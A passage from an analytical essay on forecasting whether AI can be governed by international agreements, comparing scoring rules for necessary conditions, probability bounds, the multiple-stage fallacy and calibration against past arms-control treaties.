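One of the mixed rows contains Kosovo, Georgia and Minsk, which have identical readings on all four conditions. Kosovo and Georgia count as successes, but Minsk collapsed into a full-scale war. No scoring rule could classify all three correctly from these readings alone, whether it adds, multiplies or sets minimum requirements. Lippert suggests that Russia saw Ukraine as far more important to its security than Kosovo or Georgia, and that importance would be a fifth condition.

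An additive rule could reproduce all five combinations in the results table, but only by awarding points for great-power rivalry. The combination at Åland and Montreux, where the agreements succeeded, differs from the one in the Finnish–Russian treaties, which failed, only in having such a rivalry. Lippert had expected rivalry to make agreements harder to keep. Two treaties between the same pair of countries are little evidence that rivalry helps, and they may have failed because Finland was so much weaker than Russia.

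Lippert's conditions do not match verifiability, actor number and consensus, so the AI readings have no score under these routes. But a US–China cap on training runs would be a national limit between great powers with no demilitarised area. If the two governments checked each other without an outside body, the agreement would have the same combination as INF and CFE. If an international organisation inspected instead, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose, the combination would be one of the seven, out of 16 possible, that none of the 22 cases has.

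### Desirability and feasibility

Lamberth and Scharre claim that the chances of arms control rise with both desirability and feasibility. This comes close to a mixed rule, though they do not give a formula. Desirability is a weapon's horribleness weighed against its military value. Feasibility has four parts: clarity, the ability to comply, verification and the number of countries needed.

The paper's examples fit an additive rule for feasibility. It treats simple rules as a major advantage, but notes that the United States and the Soviet Union made several agreements with complicated ones. Those agreements had other strengths, such as needing only two parties and applying only to peacetime weapons programmes. A weakest-link rule would not count these strengths, but a minimum requirement for clarity could still fit the examples if the complicated rules were clear enough.

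Desirability is harder to turn into a formula. Bullets that leave glass in the body are horrible and give armies no special advantage, so restricting them is attractive under almost any rule. The contrast between nuclear and chemical weapons fits more than one rule. One possible rule subtracts military value from horribleness and gives military value a large weight. Another sets a cutoff for military value, above which states will not give up a weapon however horrible it is. Lamberth and Scharre do not choose between these rules.

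They also don't specify how to combine the two groups. The table compares three formulas that use desirability (D) and feasibility (F). For AI, consensus is the proxy for desirability, and feasibility is the average of verifiability and actor number.

| Formula | D = 0.9, F = 0.1 | D = 0.5, F = 0.5 | AI: D = 0.3, F = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, (D + F) ÷ 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Geometric mean, √(D × F) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
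| Lower of the two | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The average and the geometric mean both rise whenever either group improves, which fits the claim that chances rise with both. Using the lower of the two group scores fits less well, because improving the stronger group doesn't change the result. The article doesn't establish whether a very desirable but almost unworkable agreement should score 0.50 or 0.30.

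AI fails under all three formulas if the pass mark is 0.5, even though it passed on a plain average of the three conditions. It fails because the grouping raises the weight of consensus from a third to a half. An assessor who adopts the framework therefore makes an important choice about weights, perhaps without noticing.

Lamberth and Scharre call verification essential for long-term success, which seems to make a minimum score necessary on this one of the four feasibility factors. They also accept that some bans worked without formal inspections, so the minimum would have to cover any way of checking compliance, and perhaps apply only to agreements meant to last. AI's verification score of 0.6 would meet a minimum of 0.4.

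The article also describes reciprocity, a state's fear that others will respond in kind if it breaks the rules, as essential. It argues that this fear affects both whether states want restraint and whether they comply, so an assessor would have to count reciprocity under both desirability and feasibility or give it its own minimum score. A formula that follows most of the article would average the feasibility factors, take the geometric mean of that average and desirability, and set minimum scores for verifiability and reciprocity. The article gives no numbers for any of these steps.

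### Justifying the extra choices

Each mixed rule asks the assessor to make decisions that a plain average does not.

| Rule | Result for AI | Extra choices |
|---|---|---|
| Average with a floor | 0.53, but fails if consensus has a floor of 0.4 | Which conditions have floors, and how high |
| Geometric mean | 0.50, on the pass mark | What counts as zero on each scale |
| Half average, half product | 0.33, fails at 0.5 but passes at 0.31 | How much the product counts, and a new pass mark |
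| Alternative routes | 0.6 or 0.3, depending on the pairs | Which conditions belong to each route |

Munck, Møller and Skaaning point out in *Conceptualization and Measurement* that a list of attributes does not fully define a concept, because the attributes may depend on one another. They argue that researchers should give theoretical reasons both for which attributes they include and for how those attributes fit together. V-Dem can base its reasons on what people mean by democracy, but an assessor of governability is making a prediction and has to base them on what makes regimes hold or collapse.

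The assessor can set a floor based on why the condition is necessary. For example, if the largest realistic penalty for cheating is ten times the gain, the floor for verifiability should be the score that corresponds to a one-in-ten chance of detection.

An assessor using V-Dem's formula can vary the weight given to the product and see when the verdict changes. With a pass mark of 0.5, AI passes only if that weight is about 8 per cent or less. Two people who favour weights of 30 and 70 per cent would therefore both conclude that AI fails, so they do not need to agree on the exact figure.

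Routes are the hardest to justify because there are so many possibilities. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, and an assessor could pass or fail each one, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If meeting another condition can never turn a pass into a fail, only 20 remain, including the rules that pass everything and fail everything. With four conditions, the same assumption reduces 65,536 rules to 168. There are far too few past regimes to choose among that many rules, so the assessor should propose a small number of routes and explain them before looking at the cases, as Lippert did with the four hypotheses.

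An assessor can also borrow V-Dem's method of deciding in advance how a known case should score. They might decide that any acceptable rule has to fail the Biological Weapons Convention, which has broad support but weak verification, and then set a floor or an exponent that produces this result. The convention could then no longer serve as an independent test of the rule. Only a dozen or so regimes are well documented, so an assessor who fixes five or six choices this way has few cases left to test the rule.

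## How uncertainty about each condition changes the two verdicts

The readings of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3 describe how far AI meets each condition today. A forecast needs a different quantity, the chance that each condition will hold by a certain date. If consensus between two governments is 0.3 and neither is likely to change its mind, the chance that it reaches a floor of 0.4 within five years might be only 0.05. If both are about to change leaders, today's reading could be the same but the chance much higher. To estimate the chance, an assessor has to set a deadline and define when the condition holds, and can use a floor as the definition.

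Suppose verifiability has a 0.6 chance of reaching its floor by 2031, actor number a 0.7 chance and consensus a 0.3 chance. If all three conditions are necessary, the regime can succeed only if all three are met at the same time. These three probabilities alone do not determine how likely that is.

### From three chances to one

If the conditions are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about the others, the assessor can multiply:

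0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.126

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a one in eight chance that all three conditions hold. The geometric mean is the cube root of that product, so it does not measure this chance.

To see what happens without independence, imagine 100 equally likely futures. Consensus holds in 30 of them, so all three conditions can hold together in at most 30. For the lower limit, count the failures. Verifiability fails in 40 futures, actor number in 30 and consensus in 70. Those 140 failures are enough to give every future at least one, so it is possible that all three never hold together. For n conditions with chances p₁ to pₙ, the limits are:

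max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ chance that all hold ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

*Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) credits the mathematician Maurice Fréchet with proving in 1935 that these are the tightest limits possible without information about how the events are related. The upper limit equals the weakest-link score, so an assessor who applies the weakest-link rule to chances is assuming that the conditions overlap as much as they can.

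The lower limit is often uninformative. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on the reliability of systems with several components, points out that the limit is zero whenever the average chance is at most 1 − 1/n. For three conditions, that threshold is two-thirds. AI's average is 0.53, so its lower limit is zero. If each condition had a chance of 0.9, the lower and upper limits would be 0.7 and 0.9, and the overlap would matter much less.

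Overlap between the conditions also affects the verdict of an assessor who requires any two of the three. The table gives four patterns of overlap, all consistent with the conditions having chances of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3.

| How the conditions go together | Chance that all three hold | Chance that at least two hold |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.126 | 0.558 |
| Consensus only where verifiability holds, and verifiability only where actor number holds | 0.3 | 0.6 |
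| Either all three hold or exactly one does | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Either exactly two hold or none does | 0 | 0.8 |

In the third pattern, the two assessors agree in every future, because any future with two conditions also has the third. In the last pattern, they disagree in 80 of 100 futures. The average of the three chances is 0.53 in every row, so it does not reflect this difference.

### One political change, several conditions

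Engineers have long worried about common causes of failure, such as a fire that disables several safety systems at once. A change of political leadership can likewise remove several obstacles at once. The Soviet Union had refused to admit inspectors under SALT I. *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference* (Hotta 2021) describes how, after Mikhail Gorbachev took office in 1985, it made concessions on on-site inspection at the Stockholm Conference on disarmament in Europe. The historian Vladislav Zubok writes that the threat of nuclear disaster gave the new leaders an important reason to disarm, but that Gorbachev's personality and plans for reform mattered at least as much. The National Security Archive (2019) reports that during the INF negotiations of 1987, proposals for even more intrusive inspections came mostly from the Soviet side.

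An assessor in 1984 might have multiplied a small chance that the Soviet government would want restraint by a small chance that it would admit inspectors, and so counted much of the same obstacle twice.

In a book on arms control between adversaries, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from domestic political change can make agreements possible, sometimes with intensive verification and sometimes with very little. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a shock, such as a terrorist attack using AI or a near miss, could also persuade rivals to cooperate quickly and deeply, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did.

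Suppose there is a 0.25 chance of such a political opening by 2031. With an opening, consensus and verifiability each have a 0.9 chance of holding. Without one, consensus has a chance of 0.1 and verifiability 0.5. These figures average out to the original 0.3 and 0.6. If actor number stays at 0.7 either way, and nothing else links the conditions, the chance that all three hold is:

0.25 × (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7) + 0.75 × (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.168

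The link raises the chance by a third, from 0.126 to about 0.17. With the link included, the chance is 0.57 once an opening has come and under 0.04 if one never comes, so the forecast should change with news of an opening.

Conditions can also work against each other. A cheap way to train dangerous models might frighten the United States and China into agreeing while giving dozens of other developers the same capability. Consensus would then tend to form just as the number of actors became less favorable, which could push the chance below 0.126.

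Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, warns that a single model of how uncertain inputs are related can look more precise than the evidence allows. An assessor may still know the direction of the relationship. If meeting some conditions never makes another less likely, the probability that AI meets all of them lies between 0.126 and 0.3.

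### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some people who forecast AI's risks distrust multiplying probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on those risks, calls the usual mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone lists many stages that an outcome supposedly requires, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them into a tiny number.

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of becoming the Republican presidential nominee. Silver listed six stages, from an early "free-for-all" to an "endgame" at the party convention, and gave Trump at most a 50 per cent chance of passing each. Multiplying six 50 per cent chances gives 1.6 per cent. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction market prices implied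 about 75 per cent.

Yudkowsky thinks the most important error is forgetting to estimate the probability of each stage on the assumption that every earlier stage succeeded. A Trump who had already won four stages was a much stronger candidate than the one Silver was imagining in August. Even forecasters who know this find it hard to revise their beliefs enough for a success they have only imagined.

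A list can also include stages that turn out to be unnecessary. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a more cautious account of the argument, notes that Trump won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight, so he had no sixth stage to pass. People also tend to avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

An assessor can easily divide a treaty in this way. Suppose they list eight steps towards a cap on training runs, including opening talks, agreeing on a threshold, choosing inspectors and ratifying the text, and give each a chance of 0.8. The product is 0.17. But governments that have agreed on inspectors have already shown that they want a deal, which makes them more likely to ratify it. If the first step has a chance of 0.8 and each later step has a chance of 0.95 once the earlier ones have succeeded, the product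 is 0.56.

Yudkowsky goes too far in advising against this style of reasoning altogether. Yudkowsky had criticised Jeff Kaufman's step-by-step estimate of the chance that future doctors will revive someone cryonically frozen after death. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that each estimate already assumed success at the earlier steps, and that there was only one realistic route to revival. Kaufman admitted that an early version had given too much probability to failure for "other" reasons, but defended the method. Businesses use it to estimate how many people will complete every step towards a purchase, and Kaufman says it works much better than guessing the overall rate. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting competition, who recalled that the top forecasters used the method all the time.

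Kaufman's defence applies only partly to treaties, because a business can measure how many customers complete each step, while someone assessing a new regime mostly has to guess. But a single guess for the whole treaty would be no better.

### When a low product is right

In governance, the clearest case of the fallacy is to multiply alternatives as though they were requirements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent ways to check how developers use large numbers of AI chips:

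- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Any one of these six could verify compliance if states implemented it fully. Suppose each has a 0.3 chance of working well enough. If a treaty needs all six, its chance is 0.3⁶, or less than one in a thousand. If it needs only one, its chance is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 0.88. Both figures assume that the six succeed or fail independently. If they would succeed or fail together, perhaps because they all require the same government to cooperate, the chance that at least one works is only 0.3.

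The objection does much less to improve the verdict on AI in the three-condition example. Most of the pessimism comes from the 0.3 assigned to consensus, and the product could not exceed 0.3 even if the other two conditions were certain to hold. Someone more optimistic would have to argue that the probability of consensus is above 0.3 or that a regime could succeed without it.

History also gives some reason to expect a low probability. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) describes arms control as exceedingly rare, mainly because monitoring can reveal too much. A forecast that rated most treaties as likely would be hard to reconcile with that record.

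An assessor can check a low product by merging steps. If "the governments agree on a threshold" and "the governments agree on inspectors" each get 0.8, the assessor should estimate the chance that the governments agree on both. If that estimate is 0.8, the second agreement is certain once the first exists, so multiplying by 0.8 twice was a mistake. If it is about 0.64, listing the two agreements separately did not distort the product.

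### Doubt about the rule

Even if the probabilities assigned to the conditions are careful, the conditions may not be necessary. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) examines this kind of doubt in scientific risk assessments. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure depends on the report's argument being sound. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand of the catastrophe. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

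The same formula can combine the two scoring rules. If q is the assessor's confidence that all three conditions are necessary, then:

chance of success = q × (chance if they are necessary) + (1 − q) × (chance if an additive rule is right)

Uncertainty about whether a condition is necessary makes a firm "no" less firm. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that no regime can survive without verifiability, and is judging the weapon that three countries can build in secret. The chance of success is 0 if verifiability is necessary and, say, 0.5 if it is not, so the overall chance is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* states the general limit that someone who is 99 per cent sure of an argument can use it to cut a probability by a factor of at most 100.

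If all three conditions are necessary, the chance that AI can be governed is 0.126, assuming that the conditions are independent and that nothing else is needed. The additive rule gives an average reading of 0.53, but the assessor has to calibrate that score to get a probability, by checking how often past regimes with similar scores succeeded. The average also uses the readings in their original sense, as degrees rather than probabilities.

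Suppose ten past regimes had averages close to AI's and four of them held, giving a chance of 0.4. An assessor with 60 per cent confidence in the necessary-condition rule would calculate:

0.6 × 0.126 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.24

Using 0.53 without calibration would have given a combined chance of 0.29. The calibrated figure is uncertain because it rests on only ten cases. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for four successes in ten cases is 0.12 to 0.74, which would put the combined chance between 0.12 and 0.37.

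Nate Silver's early forecast of Trump's chances shows why calibration matters. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports his later admission that the odds had not come from a statistical model. The six 50 per cent chances were a pundit's guesses, though they looked like measurements. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agrees that forecasting without a model was a mistake and argues that the polling data had pointed to Trump for a long time.

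### Small errors near a floor

A small measurement error can make a technology fail the necessary-condition rule while barely changing its additive score. Suppose the true level of consensus is 0.42 and an assessor reads it as 0.39. AI then falls below the floor of 0.4, but its average drops only from 0.57 to 0.56.

Such errors would be common. If assessors' readings are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.05, about a third of assessors would score a true 0.42 below 0.4. If all three readings vary this much, fewer than one assessor in 100 would calculate an average below 0.5.

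Each additional floor makes it more likely that a technology will be failed by mistake. If the true value is 0.45 on all three conditions, each reading has an 84 per cent chance of reaching the floor of 0.4. If the errors are independent, all three readings reach it only 60 per cent of the time, so four assessors in ten would fail a technology that meets every floor.

Small errors in the condition scores can also change the verdict under additive scoring when the average is close to the pass mark, as AI's original average of 0.53 is.

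*Sensitivity in risk analyses with uncertain numbers* (Ferson and Tucker, 2006) defines sensitivity analysis as the study of how changes in a model's inputs affect its results. For a floor, the simplest version is to state how large an error would reverse the verdict. An assessor can also replace the yes or no with the chance that the true value reaches the floor. With the scatter above and no other information, that chance is about 42 per cent for a reading of 0.39 and about 58 per cent for a reading of 0.41. The difference of 0.02 then changes the result by about 16 percentage points instead of reversing it.

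### Reporting a range

An assessor can give the verdict as a range of probabilities instead of calling AI "governable" or "ungovernable". If the chances for verifiability, actor number and consensus could each be 0.1 higher or lower, and the conditions are independent or tend to hold together, the chance that all three hold lies between 0.06 and 0.4. With 60 per cent confidence in the necessary-condition rule, and the remaining 40 per cent on the additive score with its calibration interval of 0.12 to 0.74, the overall chance that AI can be governed is between 8 and 54 per cent, with a central estimate of 24 per cent.

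One end of that range combines the least favourable values and the other combines the most favourable, so the extremes are less likely than the middle. The range is still wide, and reporting a single figure would hide how little the assessor knows. The assessor should also name the regime and the deadline, and state the 60 per cent separately so that a reader who puts a different probability on consensus being necessary can redo the calculation.

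A government can do more with a probability than with a yes or no. At 24 per cent, it might reasonably pay for negotiations and tests of monitoring equipment but refuse to base its security on a treaty. The assessor can also tell officials what to watch for. In the example of the political opening, the chance that all three conditions hold rises from 17 to 57 per cent if the opening comes, so a government that expected one might prepare its inspection plans in advance.
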